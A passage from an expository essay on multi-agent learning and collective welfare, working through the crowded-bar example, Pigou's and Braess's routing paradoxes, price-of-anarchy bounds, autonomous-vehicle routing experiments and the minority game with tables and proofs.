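Here $u$ is 1 if the product in brackets is positive and 0 otherwise. A value of 1 means the reward and G always agree.

For the one-night bar, only pairs that compare the valuable night with a worthless one matter, because two worthless nights give the same reward and the same G. For these pairs, the degree of factoredness is the probability that at most five others attend the valuable night. If the others choose among the seven nights at random, this probability is 94% in a group of 21 agents and about one in a million in the original group of 168.

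With 21 agents, the selfish reward starts out almost perfectly aligned with G. But by following it, the agents learn to attend the valuable night more often, and this reduces the alignment. It falls to 2% by the time each agent attends half the time, and to zero when they all attend every week.

An average over random situations is therefore a poor test of a reward. The 94% figure is accurate for untrained agents but almost irrelevant to trained ones. The measure also counts agreements without considering how much each one matters, so many trivial agreements can hide a few serious conflicts. Wolpert and Tumer advise designers who can't achieve perfect alignment everywhere to give it more weight as the agents approach an equilibrium.

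### Twenty-one agents at the bar

We can follow G step by step as these 21 agents learn. Random choice puts three of them on the valuable night on average, and selfish learning adds more:

| Visitors | Reward of the latest arrival | Total loss to the others | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.25 | 1.54 | 12.74 |
| 4 | 3.59 | 1.96 | 14.38 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 2.34 | 15.45 |
| 7 | 2.18 | 2.37 | 15.26 |
| 11 | 1.12 | 2.03 | 12.31 |
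| 21 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 4.44 |

G first rises from 12.74 to 15.45, its best possible value. It starts to fall with the seventh visitor, drops below its starting level with the eleventh, and is 4.44 with all 21 present, even though each visitor gained by coming. Only the number of agents that had learned to come changed at the turning point, not the agents themselves, their rewards or how they learned.

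Attendance would fluctuate in a real run, which changes the numbers slightly. If all the agents become more likely to attend at the same pace, the average G starts at 11.41, peaks at 14.55 when each goes 31% of the time, and still ends at 4.44. The same calculation for other group sizes gives a different path each time:

| Agents | G under random choice | Highest average G | G when all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
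| 6 | 4.55 | 15.45 | 15.45 |
| 14 | 8.88 | 14.73 | 9.50 |
| 21 | 11.41 | 14.55 | 4.44 |
| 168 | 3.50 | 3.50 | Almost 0 |

With six agents or fewer, G rises throughout. With seven to 14, it rises and then falls, but ends above its starting value. With 15 or more, it ends below its starting value, and with 46 or more, it falls from the start. An experimenter who tested selfish rewards on six agents would see only improvement, and could easily conclude that the same rewards were safe for 60.

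A rise and fall like this also makes early results misleading. In the first part of training with 21 agents, individual competence and G rise together, so a researcher who stopped there would report that selfish rewards work well.

### The function that selfish learners climb

Selfish learners in a crowd do collectively climb a function, but it isn't G. The economist Robert Rosenthal found this function in 1973 for congestion games, in which agents choose among resources and the reward from a resource depends only on how many others choose it. The bar is such a game. Rosenthal's function is known as a potential, though it has nothing to do with the potentials that designers use to shape rewards. For nights $k$ with $x_k$ visitors and reward $r_k(x_k)$ per visitor, it is

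$$\Psi = \sum_k \sum_{j=1}^{x_k} r_k(j)$$

To calculate it, imagine that the visitors arrive one at a time. Add up what each receives on arrival, and ignore any later losses.

If an agent moves from night $k$ to night $l$, the sum for night $k$ loses its last term, $r_k(x_k)$, and the sum for night $l$ gains a new term, $r_l(x_l + 1)$. So

$$\Delta\Psi = r_l(x_l + 1) - r_k(x_k)$$

When one agent changes its choice, $\Psi$ changes by exactly as much as that agent's own reward. Every selfish improvement therefore raises $\Psi$. Since there are only finitely many ways to distribute the agents, a group whose members improve one at a time must eventually stop, and it stops at a Nash equilibrium.

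G, by contrast, is $\sum_k x_k\,r_k(x_k)$, which counts every visitor's reward at the final attendance. $\Psi$ exceeds G by the total loss that later arrivals impose on earlier ones. With 21 agents and one valuable night, $\Psi$ rises from 15.19 with three visitors to 24.40 with six and 37.43 with 21, although G falls after the sixth visitor.

The potential $\Psi$ also explains the strange result with 168 agents and seven equal nights. The perfectly even spread gives $\Psi$ its highest possible value, 37.89, while the lopsided arrangement that is best for G has a $\Psi$ of only 26.43. Selfish learners that spread out evenly are therefore close to maximising $\Psi$ rather than G.

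$\Psi$ and G sometimes rise and fall together. If every resource gives each of its users $a_k/\sqrt{x_k}$, for example, $\Psi$ is almost exactly twice G when crowds are large. Selfish agents then spread themselves over the resources nearly optimally, even though they crowd each other.

Some terms in this area are easy to misread. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* describes games with a potential, including congestion games, as having "aligned incentives", but the incentives are aligned with the potential $\Psi$, which the designer may not care about. Wolpert and Tumer use "exact potential game" as another name for a game in which every agent's reward is G, but the bar with equal-share rewards is also an exact potential game, and G collapses in it.

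Most games have no such function. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* contrasts potential games with "harmonic" ones, in which agents that keep switching to better replies may never stop. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that simultaneous gradient learning can reproduce any continuous motion, including cycles and unlimited growth. The equation for $dG/dt$ still gives the direction of G at each moment, but there is no general rule for where G will end up.

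### When selfish learning helps

Some externalities are positive. Balduzzi and colleagues describe two firms with profits $w_1 w_2 - \frac{\epsilon}{2}w_1^2$ and $w_1 w_2 - \frac{\epsilon}{2}w_2^2$, where $\epsilon$ is small. Each firm's activity makes the other's more profitable. If both start at 1, they expand without limit, and total profit grows with them. The researchers treat this growth as a defect in the game because the learners move away from the equilibrium at zero and never settle. But for a designer whose G is total profit, the equilibrium is the bad outcome, and selfish learning helps by moving the firms away from it.

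In other games, selfish agents raise the average reward by avoiding redundant contributions. *Evolutionary network games* (2014) studies agents on a network who each receive 1 if they or any of their neighbours contribute to a public good. Contributing reduces an agent's reward by $c$, so if everyone contributes, everyone gets $1 - c$. An agent with a contributing neighbour does better by stopping, and selfish agents arrange themselves so that every non-contributor still has a contributing neighbour. Contributors get $1 - c$ and the rest get 1, so the average is higher than under full cooperation. The welfare calculation is approximate because it replaces each agent's actual neighbours with an average.

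Collective payoff can recover when agents interact repeatedly. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021) simulated 1,000 selfish learners playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When they learned through brief encounters with random partners, their average payoff first fell, then rose with some setbacks to the level of full cooperation, the highest possible. A likely reason is that partners in a repeated game can retaliate against a defection, so the defector bears some of the harm it causes. An agent's learning algorithm gets no such feedback in a one-shot game.

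Payments can have a similar effect. Suppose each newcomer to the bar had to compensate the others for what they lose. The sixth visitor to the valuable night would pay 2.34 out of its reward of 2.58 and still gain. The seventh would owe 2.37 but receive only 2.18, so it would stay away, and attendance would stop at six, the best possible number. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that selfish agents may introduce payments themselves. In many games, including a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player can increase its own payoff by paying others in a way that steers their learning. In some of the cases the paper analyzes, this leads to the outcome with the highest total welfare, provided play goes on long enough that losses during learning become comparatively small.

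But money alone does not align rewards with G. A payment helps only if it charges an agent for the harm it causes. In the markets that Balduzzi and colleagues study, whatever one firm gains from another, the other loses, so dealings between firms cancel out in the total. The firms still don't maximise their total profit. Suppose agent 1 can take $w_1 w_2$ from agent 2 through effort that costs it $w_1^2/2$. The transfer cancels, so G is minus the cost of the effort, $-w_1^2/2$. If agent 1 starts with no effort and $w_2$ is positive, agent 1 learns to try harder, and G falls from its maximum of zero.

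### How hard the agents optimise

Weaker optimisation can leave a group better off. Suppose the 21 agents at the bar choose nights by the temperature rule from the original experiment and have accurate estimates of their average rewards. At a temperature of 1, about nine of them attend the valuable night and G averages 13.65, compared with 11.41 if they chose at random. At 0.1, where the agents pursue their own rewards more strongly, about 18 attend and G falls to 6.39, which is worse than random choice.

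Careful learners sometimes do less harm than careless ones. Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2020), in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, study agents that try each action $k$ times, always against new opponents, and then adopt the one with the higher average payoff. The population ends up defecting when $k = 1$, but with more trials it settles at a level of cooperation between 28% and 50%, provided the gains from defection are not too large.

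The reason is luck in the trials. Suppose a small share $p$ of the population cooperates. If an agent tries each action once, cooperation looks better only if the agent meets a cooperator when it cooperates and a defector when it defects. This has probability $p(1-p)$, which is below $p$, so cooperation dies out. If the agent tries each action twice, it is almost twice as likely to meet a cooperator at least once while cooperating. If one such meeting is enough to make cooperation look better than defection, the share of agents choosing it is close to $2p$ and cooperation spreads. So in this range more testing leads to more cooperation, although the extra cooperators have drawn the wrong conclusion from a small sample.

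A designer may not be able to keep selfish agents weak. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) models a population of learners that evolves, with higher earners reproducing more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mutant can invade exactly when it responds more strongly to payoffs than the rest of the population does, and simulated populations became ever more sensitive to payoffs. If the owners of competing agents can each choose how hard their agent optimises, they would face the same pressure to make it optimise harder.

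### Conditions for a fall

For selfish learning to end with a lower G than it began with, several things have to come together. Removing any one of them can be enough to prevent the fall:

| Condition | A case without it | G from start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Agents share a resource that gets worse with use | 21 agents at the bar, each visitor to the valuable night gets 7 however many come | 21 → 147 |
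| Nobody pays for the harm to others | 21 agents at the bar, newcomers compensate the other visitors | 12.74 → 15.45 |
| The starting point is better than the end point | Two-token agents that start with random moves | 7.5 → 10 |
| There are enough agents to overcrowd the resource | Six agents at the bar | 4.55 → 15.45 |
| The agents optimise strongly | 21 agents at the bar, held at a temperature of 1 | 11.41 → 13.65 |

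## Route choice, and limits on how far the outcome can fall

The customers of the crowded bar could destroy almost all of the benefit they shared. Drivers who each learn their own fastest route can also make one another worse off, but for many road networks mathematicians have proved a limit on the harm. For drivers, G is the negative of the average travel time, so it falls when journeys get longer.

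### Pigou's two roads

The simplest example goes back to Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). A wide road and a narrow road join the same two towns. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the drivers uses it, so it takes a full hour only if everybody does. Oh and Smith (2008), in *A Few Good Agents*, describe the same problem as a choice between driving and taking a metro with a fixed travel time.

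The average travel time is

$$x \cdot x + (1-x)\cdot 1 = 1 - x(1-x)$$

If the drivers toss coins, half of them take each road and the average is 0.75 hours. No other split gives a lower average, because $x(1-x)$ is largest when $x$ is one half.

But the drivers on the wide road spend an hour on a journey that takes the others half an hour. As they learn this, they move to the narrow road, which is never slower than the wide one. Once everyone has moved, the average journey takes an hour. The drivers who switched still take an hour, and the rest take twice as long as before.

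Suppose 90% of the drivers already use the narrow road. One more driver who joins them saves 6 minutes, but adds a total of 54 minutes to the journeys of the others. In general the newcomer saves $1-x$ hours and costs the others $x$ hours, so every switch beyond the halfway point lowers G. (A toll worth half an hour on the narrow road would stop the switching there.)

Coin-tossing happens to be optimal here, so it cannot be improved on. But the equilibrium is no improvement on any other start either, because its average of one hour is the highest that any split of the drivers can produce. If all drivers begin on the wide road, the average falls from 1 hour to 0.75 as the first half switch, then climbs back to 1 as the rest follow.

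### Braess's new road

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described networks in which a new road makes every journey longer. In a common version, 4,000 drivers travel from S to E through either A or B. The roads from S to A and from B to E are narrow, and each takes $n/100$ minutes when $n$ cars use it. The roads from A to E and from S to B always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes $20 + 45 = 65$ minutes.

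Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time at all. A driver can use both narrow roads and avoid both 45-minute ones. If the remaining drivers stay evenly split between the two old routes, the times are:

| Drivers using the link | Time with the link | Time on the old routes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
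| 3,000 | 70 | 80 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 85 | 80 |

The route with the link is always at least five minutes faster than the old ones, so selfish drivers keep switching to it until they all use it and each trip takes 80 minutes. With 500 drivers on the link, the average travel time is slightly lower than before it opened. The average rises as more drivers use the link, and with more than 1,000 it exceeds the original 65 minutes.

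Braess's paradox compares a network that has the link with one that doesn't, whereas the effect of learning is measured within a single network, before and after the drivers learn. The example shows both if the drivers start by ignoring the link or by choosing at random. When they choose at random, with a third on each route, the average journey takes 65.6 minutes, and learning makes it more than 14 minutes longer.

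In *D3C*, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) ran this experiment with four simulated drivers and the same travel times of 65 and 80 minutes. The drivers started with random strategies and used gradient descent to shorten their own commutes. Across 1,000 runs, they converged to the 80-minute equilibrium. If the random strategies favoured no route, the average commute at the start was 70 minutes by hand calculation, so learning lowered G. The network is tiny, and the drivers received exact gradients, which real drivers and most learning agents do not have. But the result is easy to interpret, because using the link is each driver's best choice whatever the others do, and the drivers learned to make that choice.

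### The price of anarchy

For costs such as travel time, the price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost:

$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{\max_{s \in \text{equilibria}} C(s)}{\min_s C(s)}$$

where $C(s)$ is the total travel time under the arrangement $s$. A value of 1 means that selfish choice loses nothing. Pigou's roads have a price of anarchy of 4/3, and Braess's network with the link has one of $80/64.7$, or about 1.24.

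Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that 4/3 is the worst possible value for any network in which delays grow linearly with traffic, as *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020) recounts. This holds for any number of roads in any layout. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga, 2012) points out that Pigou's two roads already reach this maximum. More complex networks of this kind therefore can't have a worse value.

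The bound has a short proof. Let road $e$ take $\ell_e(f_e) = a_e f_e + b_e$ when it carries traffic $f_e$, with neither $a_e$ nor $b_e$ negative. Let $f$ be the traffic at equilibrium and $g$ the traffic under any other plan for the same drivers. At equilibrium, everyone is already on a route that is fastest at current delays. So if the delays stayed as they are while the drivers moved to the routes in $g$, the total time could not fall:

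$$\sum_e f_e\,\ell_e(f_e) \le \sum_e g_e\,\ell_e(f_e)$$

The delays would in fact change. On each road, the right-hand side exceeds the true cost under $g$ by $a_e g_e(f_e - g_e)$, which can't be more than $a_e f_e^2/4$. That is at most a quarter of what the road contributes to the total time at equilibrium. Adding up the roads gives

$$C(f) \le C(g) + \tfrac14 C(f), \qquad\text{so}\qquad C(f) \le \tfrac43\,C(g)$$

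and this holds for every plan $g$, including the best one.

### Drivers who never settle

Learners may never reach an equilibrium, so a bound that covers only equilibria is of limited use. Avrim Blum, MohammadTaghi Hajiaghayi, Katrina Ligett and Aaron Roth addressed this in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (2008). *Bayes correlated equilibria, no-regret dynamics in Bayesian games* (2023) credits Blum and co-authors with extending the price of anarchy from Nash equilibria to the looser equilibria that describe the long-run play of no-regret learners.

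A no-regret learner's average regret shrinks to zero, so in the long run it does at least as well as if it had taken the best single route every day in the same traffic. The proof above uses the equilibrium only in its first inequality, which no-regret drivers satisfy on average over time. The rest of the proof applies to each day separately, so the drivers' long-run average travel time is also at most 4/3 of the optimum, even if the traffic never settles down.

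The same argument works in other games where each player's cost meets a condition called smoothness. Write $s^*$ for the best arrangement, $c_i$ for the cost to player $i$, and $s_{-i}$ for what everyone else does. A game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth if

$$\sum_i c_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s)$$

for every arrangement $s$. The left-hand side imagines that each player, one at a time, switches to its part in the best arrangement while the others stay put. In a smooth game, neither equilibria nor the long-run average of no-regret play can cost more than $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ times the optimum. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, give the values for linear congestion games in which single agents are large enough to affect the traffic: $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$, so the limit is 5/2 instead of 4/3.

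### What a bound promises

At equilibrium, selfish drivers' average journey is at most 4/3 as long as under the best possible arrangement. No starting point is better than that arrangement, so this bound also limits how far learning can lower G. Wherever the drivers begin, their average journey is at most a third longer at equilibrium than at the start. If Pigou's drivers start by choosing routes with coin tosses, their average journey grows by exactly a third.

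The bound does not guarantee that learning will help. Average travel time could rise from 45 minutes to an hour or fall from two hours to one, and either change would be consistent with the bound.

For steeper delays the limit is weaker. Suppose Pigou's narrow road takes $x^p$ hours instead of $x$. With a large $p$, it stays fast until it is nearly full and then slows down sharply:

| $p$ | Average after coin tosses | Best possible average | Average after learning | Price of anarchy |
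|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 1 | 3.51 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1 | 18.3 |

The price of anarchy grows without limit as $p$ increases, at a rate that Piliouras and colleagues give as $p/\ln p$. But learning that starts with drivers choosing roads by coin toss at most doubles the average travel time, because half of those drivers already spend an hour on the wide road. Most of the gap in the last row therefore existed before any learning took place. Oh and Smith conclude that when delays are steep, a few altruists can remove most of the loss, since the best arrangement sends few drivers down the wide road (only 4.5% when $p$ is 100).

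The bar has no useful limit of this kind. With 168 agents and one valuable night, the best possible G is about 19 billion times the G at equilibrium. On a road with linear delays, one per cent more traffic lengthens the journey by at most one per cent, whereas at the bar with all 168 agents present, one per cent more visitors would cut everyone's reward by about 24 per cent. An extra visitor can therefore do proportionally far more harm to the others than an extra driver can.

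That ratio is so large partly because of where zero falls on the reward scale. Suppose every customer also received 1 each week whichever night it chose. All choices would stay the same, and learning would still lead to a total 15.45 below the best outcome, but the ratio would drop from 19 billion to 1.09. Piliouras and colleagues make a similar objection to the price of anarchy in general. They prove that the usual limit disappears if the constant part of a linear cost can be negative, even when every cost a player can incur is positive. Such constants can change the ratio without affecting how anyone learns.

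Piliouras and colleagues also find that the bounds can be too pessimistic for some learners. Many of the equilibria that researchers use to show that a bound can't be improved are unstable, so learners who start almost anywhere move away from them. This doesn't help in the Braess network, because every driver there has a reason to use the link whatever the others do.

The bounds are too optimistic for other learners. Suppose there are two identical roads, and each takes $x^p$ hours when a fraction $x$ of drivers use it. An even split is both the equilibrium and the optimum, and every trip then takes $0.5^p$ hours. But if all drivers overreact to yesterday's delays and switch roads together, every trip takes an hour, which is $2^p$ times as long. Piliouras and colleagues prove that common learning algorithms can produce this ratio as a long-run average when they respond strongly to delays.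 Even for linear delays the ratio is 2, above the bound of 4/3. The no-regret bound doesn't apply, because each driver would have averaged half an hour by staying on one road. This slowdown comes from poor learning, unlike the one in Braess's example, which results from drivers learning well.

### Routers that already know the traffic

Data networks face the same problem as road networks. A router passes packets of data on towards their destination, and many routers use a shortest-path algorithm, which picks the cheapest route for the packets at hand. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, a paper that first appeared in 2002, gave simulated routers an idealised version of this algorithm with full knowledge of recent loads throughout the network. One of their networks has the same layout as the Braess example. The average cost per packet,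 in arbitrary units, was:

| Load | Without the new link | With the new link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.50 | 31.00 |
| 2 | 61.00 | 52.00 |
| 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 |
| 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 |

The link nearly halved the cost for light traffic but raised it by a fifth for the heaviest load. As in the bar example, the harm appeared only above a certain level of crowding.

These selfish routers calculated their routes rather than learning them, so the experiment has no learning curve that could fall. It shows where selfish learning would lead if it worked perfectly. At a load of 4, the equilibrium cost is about 87.2 by hand calculation, almost the same as in the simulation. Splitting the traffic evenly among the three routes would lower the cost to 73.6. Better information about the traffic wouldn't have prevented the higher cost, since the routers already had it.

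Wolpert and Tumer trained other routers on a reward designed to account for effects on other traffic. These routers, which occasionally had help from exact calculations, averaged 73.41 with the link at the same load. They had less information than the shortest-path routers but did better as a group. The experiment included no routers that learned from selfish rewards, so we can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the learning method.

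### Vehicles that learn their routes

More recent experiments train autonomous vehicles in traffic simulators. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulated 22 human drivers who choose every day between a short route without right of way and a longer one with it. Over 200 days, the drivers settled on the short route, with an average travel time of 53.1 seconds. The researchers then replaced ten of them with autonomous vehicles that learned to shorten their own journeys. They tested seven standard algorithms, each for about 8,000 simulated days and in ten separate runs.

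In the final test, all seven algorithms left the 22 drivers with a longer average journey than before. Two variants of the PPO algorithm did best, with averages of 54.0 and 57.4 seconds. The other five averaged between 67.0 and 71.8 seconds, and their vehicles were still choosing routes more or less at random.

The vehicles lowered G, as in Braess's network, but here the cause was that most of the algorithms failed to find the best selfish choice. With everyone on the short route, traffic was already at its optimum, and no driver could gain by leaving. The algorithms that learned to stay on that route did the least damage, so more competent learning harmed the group less. A single learning vehicle found the right route with every algorithm the researchers tried, and problems began when three to five vehicles learned at once. The result is therefore only weak evidence that selfish skill is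 harmful, though it is good evidence that simultaneous learning is hard.

The results were more worrying in a second version of the experiment, where the human drivers could also change routes in response. The two PPO variants still settled, but on the longer route, with averages of 70.1 and 72.3 seconds. It is also an equilibrium for all drivers to take the longer route, because a driver who switches routes alone arrives later. Here the vehicles did learn a good response to the traffic around them, but that traffic had moved to a worse state while they were learning.

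In this deliberately simple network, every driver departs at the same time each day, and identical choices always produce identical travel times. Psarou and colleagues use the experiment to illustrate a position paper, and they argue that existing simulators are too inaccurate to train such vehicles safely before they enter real traffic.

A follow-up, *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026), used maps of real towns. It simulated 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt, Germany, and 523 in Provins, France, each with four possible routes. Human drivers adjusted their choices for 300 days. Independent learners then replaced some of these drivers and trained for 10,000 days to minimise their own travel times.

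When 40% of the vehicles in Ingolstadt were learning, the remaining human drivers' travel times rose by 1.66%, while the learners' fell by 3.74%. Across all vehicles, travel times fell by 0.50%. Selfish learning therefore mostly shifted travel time from the learners to the human drivers. The 0.50% overall improvement is uncertain, as its standard deviation was 0.41 percentage points across only three runs.

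The researchers stopped the human drivers from learning once the autonomous vehicles arrived, which is one reason for caution. The humans kept choosing routes with the same probabilities, even as their journeys got longer. Drivers in a real town would look for faster routes, and in the 22-driver network this kind of response led everyone to the longer road.

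## When agents learn to predict the crowd

When drivers all switch to the road that was faster yesterday, they can make it slower today. In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur turned this kind of self-defeating forecast into a puzzle about a bar, and physicists later reduced it to a game simple enough to solve mathematically. In that game, agents that learn can do much worse than agents that toss coins. The cause is different from the one in the bar with seven nights, because the individual rewards in this game are aligned with G.

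### Arthur's bar

Every week, a fixed number of people decide whether to go to the El Farol bar in Santa Fe. In Arthur's version, the evening is enjoyable if at most 60% of them go, and worse than staying at home if more do. In its restatement of the problem, *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) explains that people can't communicate, so each person must decide from past attendance alone.

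The bar is packed if everybody expects a quiet night and empty if everybody expects a crowd, so any forecast they all share turns out wrong, however well reasoned. Arthur gave each simulated person a different handful of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and let each follow whichever rule had recently been most accurate. Average attendance settled near 60%, but weekly attendance kept fluctuating.

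Those fluctuations matter more than the average. Attendance of 100% one week and 20% the next also averages 60%, but the room is miserably crowded for everyone the first week and two-thirds empty the second.

### The minority game

*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) simplified the problem further. In its game, an odd number $N$ of agents each choose side A or side B, and everyone on the side with fewer agents wins a point. The agents learn only which side won, not by how much.

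Each agent remembers the last $m$ winning sides, where $m$ is its memory length. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible history. For $m = 2$, one such table is:

| Last two winning sides | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose | B | A | A | B |

A strategy makes one of two choices for each of the $2^m$ possible histories, so there are $2^{2^m}$ possible strategies. That is 16 for a memory of two, 256 for three and 65,536 for four. At the start, each agent draws a small number of strategies, $s$, at random and keeps them for the whole game. After every round, it gives a point to each of its strategies that would have picked the winning side, whether or not it used that strategy. In the next round it follows the strategy with the most points.

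The number of winners, G, is at most $(N-1)/2$. If $n$ agents choose side A, G is highest when $n$ is as close as possible to $N/2$, so researchers measure the waste by the variance of $n$, written $\sigma^2$. The benchmark is a group of agents that each toss a fair coin. *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games* derives $\sigma^2 = N/4$ for this group. Each agent contributes a variance of 1/4, and independent variances add. With 101 coin-tossers, the variance is about 25, and by hand calculation an average of 46.5 agents win each round out of a possible 50.

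The individual reward in this game is aligned with G, the number of winners. An agent on the larger side gains by moving only if the other side is still smaller after the move, in which case G also rises by one. If the split is 51 to 50, an agent that moves from the larger side loses either way, and G stays at 50. An agent that leaves the winning side loses its own point, and G falls by one. Paying every agent G instead of its own point would therefore not change which side each agent prefers.

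### Worse than tossing coins

De Cara, Pla and Guinea, in *Competition, efficiency and collective behavior in the "El Farol" bar model*, mapped three regimes that earlier simulations had found. The regime depends mainly on the ratio of possible histories to agents, $2^m/N$. For 101 agents with two strategies each:

| Memory length | $2^m/N$ | Fluctuations compared with coin-tossing |
|---|---|---|
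| 2 | 0.04 | Larger |
| 6 | 0.63 | Smaller |
| 10 | 10.1 | About the same |

With a memory of two, there are only 16 possible strategies. An agent that draws two at random has a 12% chance of holding the one that currently has the highest score, so about 12 of the 101 agents hold it. All of them use it, so they switch sides together.

A crowd does less damage if another group, its "anticrowd", always does the opposite. *Crowd-anticrowd model of the Minority Game* explains the size of the fluctuations by how fully each crowd and its anticrowd cancel out. But the opposite of the best-scoring strategy is the worst-scoring one, and an agent uses that only if it has nothing better. In this example, the agent would have to draw the worst strategy twice, and on average only 0.4 agents do. A crowd of 12 with almost no anticrowd would by itself add about 35 to the variance, more than all 101 agents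 would produce by tossing coins.

With a memory of six, there are so many strategies that few agents hold similar ones. The crowds are smaller, and each is closer in size to the group using the opposite strategy, so their choices cancel more fully than random choices do. With a memory of ten, the agents' strategies have so little in common that their choices are effectively independent.

Crowds and anticrowds can also cancel better if agents rely less on their strategies' scores. *Generalized strategies in the Minority Game* calculates that the combined choices of agents with short memories fluctuate less than those of coin-tossers once the agents use their lower-scoring strategies often enough, because this makes the anticrowds larger. A higher temperature also helped the agents at the crowded bar, but by keeping them away from the night they preferred.

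In the worst case, all 101 agents hold all 16 strategies. Suppose the last two winning sides were A and then B. At first, no strategy has done better than any other after this history, so the agents choose at random and split almost evenly. If side A wins, every strategy that picks A after this history gains a point.

The next time the same history comes up, the best strategies all pick A. Everybody goes to A, so the smaller side, B, is empty and nobody wins. Strategies that pick B now gain a point, which levels the scores again, and the cycle starts over. Agents that followed their scores were right about which side had won last time, but they all acted on the same information.

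De Cara and colleagues simulated this case and found the same pattern. In half of the rounds the agents split almost evenly, and in the rest almost all of them chose the same side. By hand calculation, about 23 of the 101 agents win in an average round, half as many as when agents choose by flipping coins.

The same researchers also compared outcomes before and after agents began acting on what they had learned. They had 1,001 agents with short memories choose at random for 2,048 rounds while the strategies' scores accumulated, then let the agents use the scores. Lopsided rounds appeared immediately and continued. Nothing else had changed, so this is good evidence that learning made the outcome worse.

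When every agent is on side A, each could have won by switching alone, so each has made the worst choice available. In the first section's terms, these agents become less competent when they start to follow their scores, and G falls as a result. The fall is therefore not evidence that greater competence lowers G. De Cara and colleagues note that the agents with access to the best-scoring strategies earn less than the others, who choose more or less at random and benefit from the crowd's mistakes.

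### A shared signal is enough

Agents can crowd together just by reacting to the same signal with similar rules, even if the signal contains no real information about the crowd. In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, Cavagna replaced the record of winning sides with a random, invented one, and the fluctuations hardly changed. He concluded that the game's main features do not depend on memory of real events. *Minority Games* (2008), a review, adds the condition that every agent must receive the same invented record at the same time.

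Different improvements to the agents can therefore have opposite effects. Challet and Zhang found that groups of 1,001 agents fluctuated less as their memory increased from six to eight to ten. This fits the three regimes, since $2^{10}/1{,}001$ is close to 1, near the point where cancellation works best. When they mixed agents with different memory lengths in one game, those with longer memories earned more, although the advantage levelled off at a memory of about six.

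As the researchers raised the number of strategies per agent from two to nine, the agents switched more often and generally won less. An agent with nine strategies can always find one that has done well lately, but it switches even when that strategy leads by only one point, which may mean very little.

Copying the winners also backfired when it removed variety. In one experiment, Challet and Zhang repeatedly replaced the worst player with a copy of the best one. The fluctuations shrank over time when each copy had one new strategy, but exact copies filled the population with clones, which wasted an enormous number of points.

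### Agents that allow for their own effect

Agents in the minority game mistakenly score their strategies as if their own choices didn't affect the size of the crowd on each side. Suppose 51 agents pick side A and 50 pick side B, so B wins. The 51 losers all credit their strategies that picked B. But if any one of them had switched, B would have had 51 agents and the switcher would still have lost.

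Marsili, Challet and Zecchina, in *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem* (1999), worked out what happens when agents correct this mistake. In their version, the reward depends on how lopsided the crowd is. Write $a_i = +1$ if agent $i$ chooses side A and $a_i = -1$ if it chooses B, and let $D$ be the sum of all the $a_i$, which is the number of agents on A minus the number on B. Then

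$$r_i = -a_i D \qquad\text{and}\qquad G = \sum_i r_i = -D^2$$

Agents on the smaller side gain $|D|$ each and those on the larger side lose $|D|$ each. If one agent changes sides, G changes by exactly twice as much as that agent's own reward does, so this version is also aligned.

In the 51-to-50 example, $D = 1$ and an agent on side A receives −1. The ordinary scoring rule gives side B +1. If the agent actually switched to B, $D$ would become −1 and the agent would still receive −1, so the rule overrates the switch by 2. There is no error when an unused strategy picks the same side as the one in use. Two randomly drawn strategies disagree half the time, so the average error is 1.

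Marsili and colleagues corrected this error with a bonus, $\eta$, which each agent adds to the score of the strategy it is using. At $\eta = 0$ the agents behave as usual, and at $\eta = 1$ the bonus cancels the average error. An agent with the bonus keeps its strategy unless another is better by more than the agent's own effect on the crowd.

At $\eta = 1$ the agents settle into Nash equilibria, and their learning reduces the fluctuations towards a local minimum. In effect, they maximise the group's total reward by pursuing their own. Without the bonus, the agents learn to make the outcome unpredictable. Once there are enough of them, no strategy is better than any other on average, and large fluctuations remain.

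Any positive bonus improves both the agents' own rewards and G. In large groups, even an arbitrarily small bonus cuts the fluctuations by a definite amount. All the agents make the same error in the same direction, so their small corrections add up, even though one agent in a thousand hardly affects the crowd.

The solution is exact only for infinitely many agents, and the researchers gave the agents random signals instead of a real history. Within those limits, it answers the question left open by the worst case by showing that the loss comes from agents misjudging their own rewards. Better judgement removes the loss without any change to the rewards. It would not have helped at the crowded bar, because each agent was already right that it would get a higher reward on the valuable night.

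### Seven small language models

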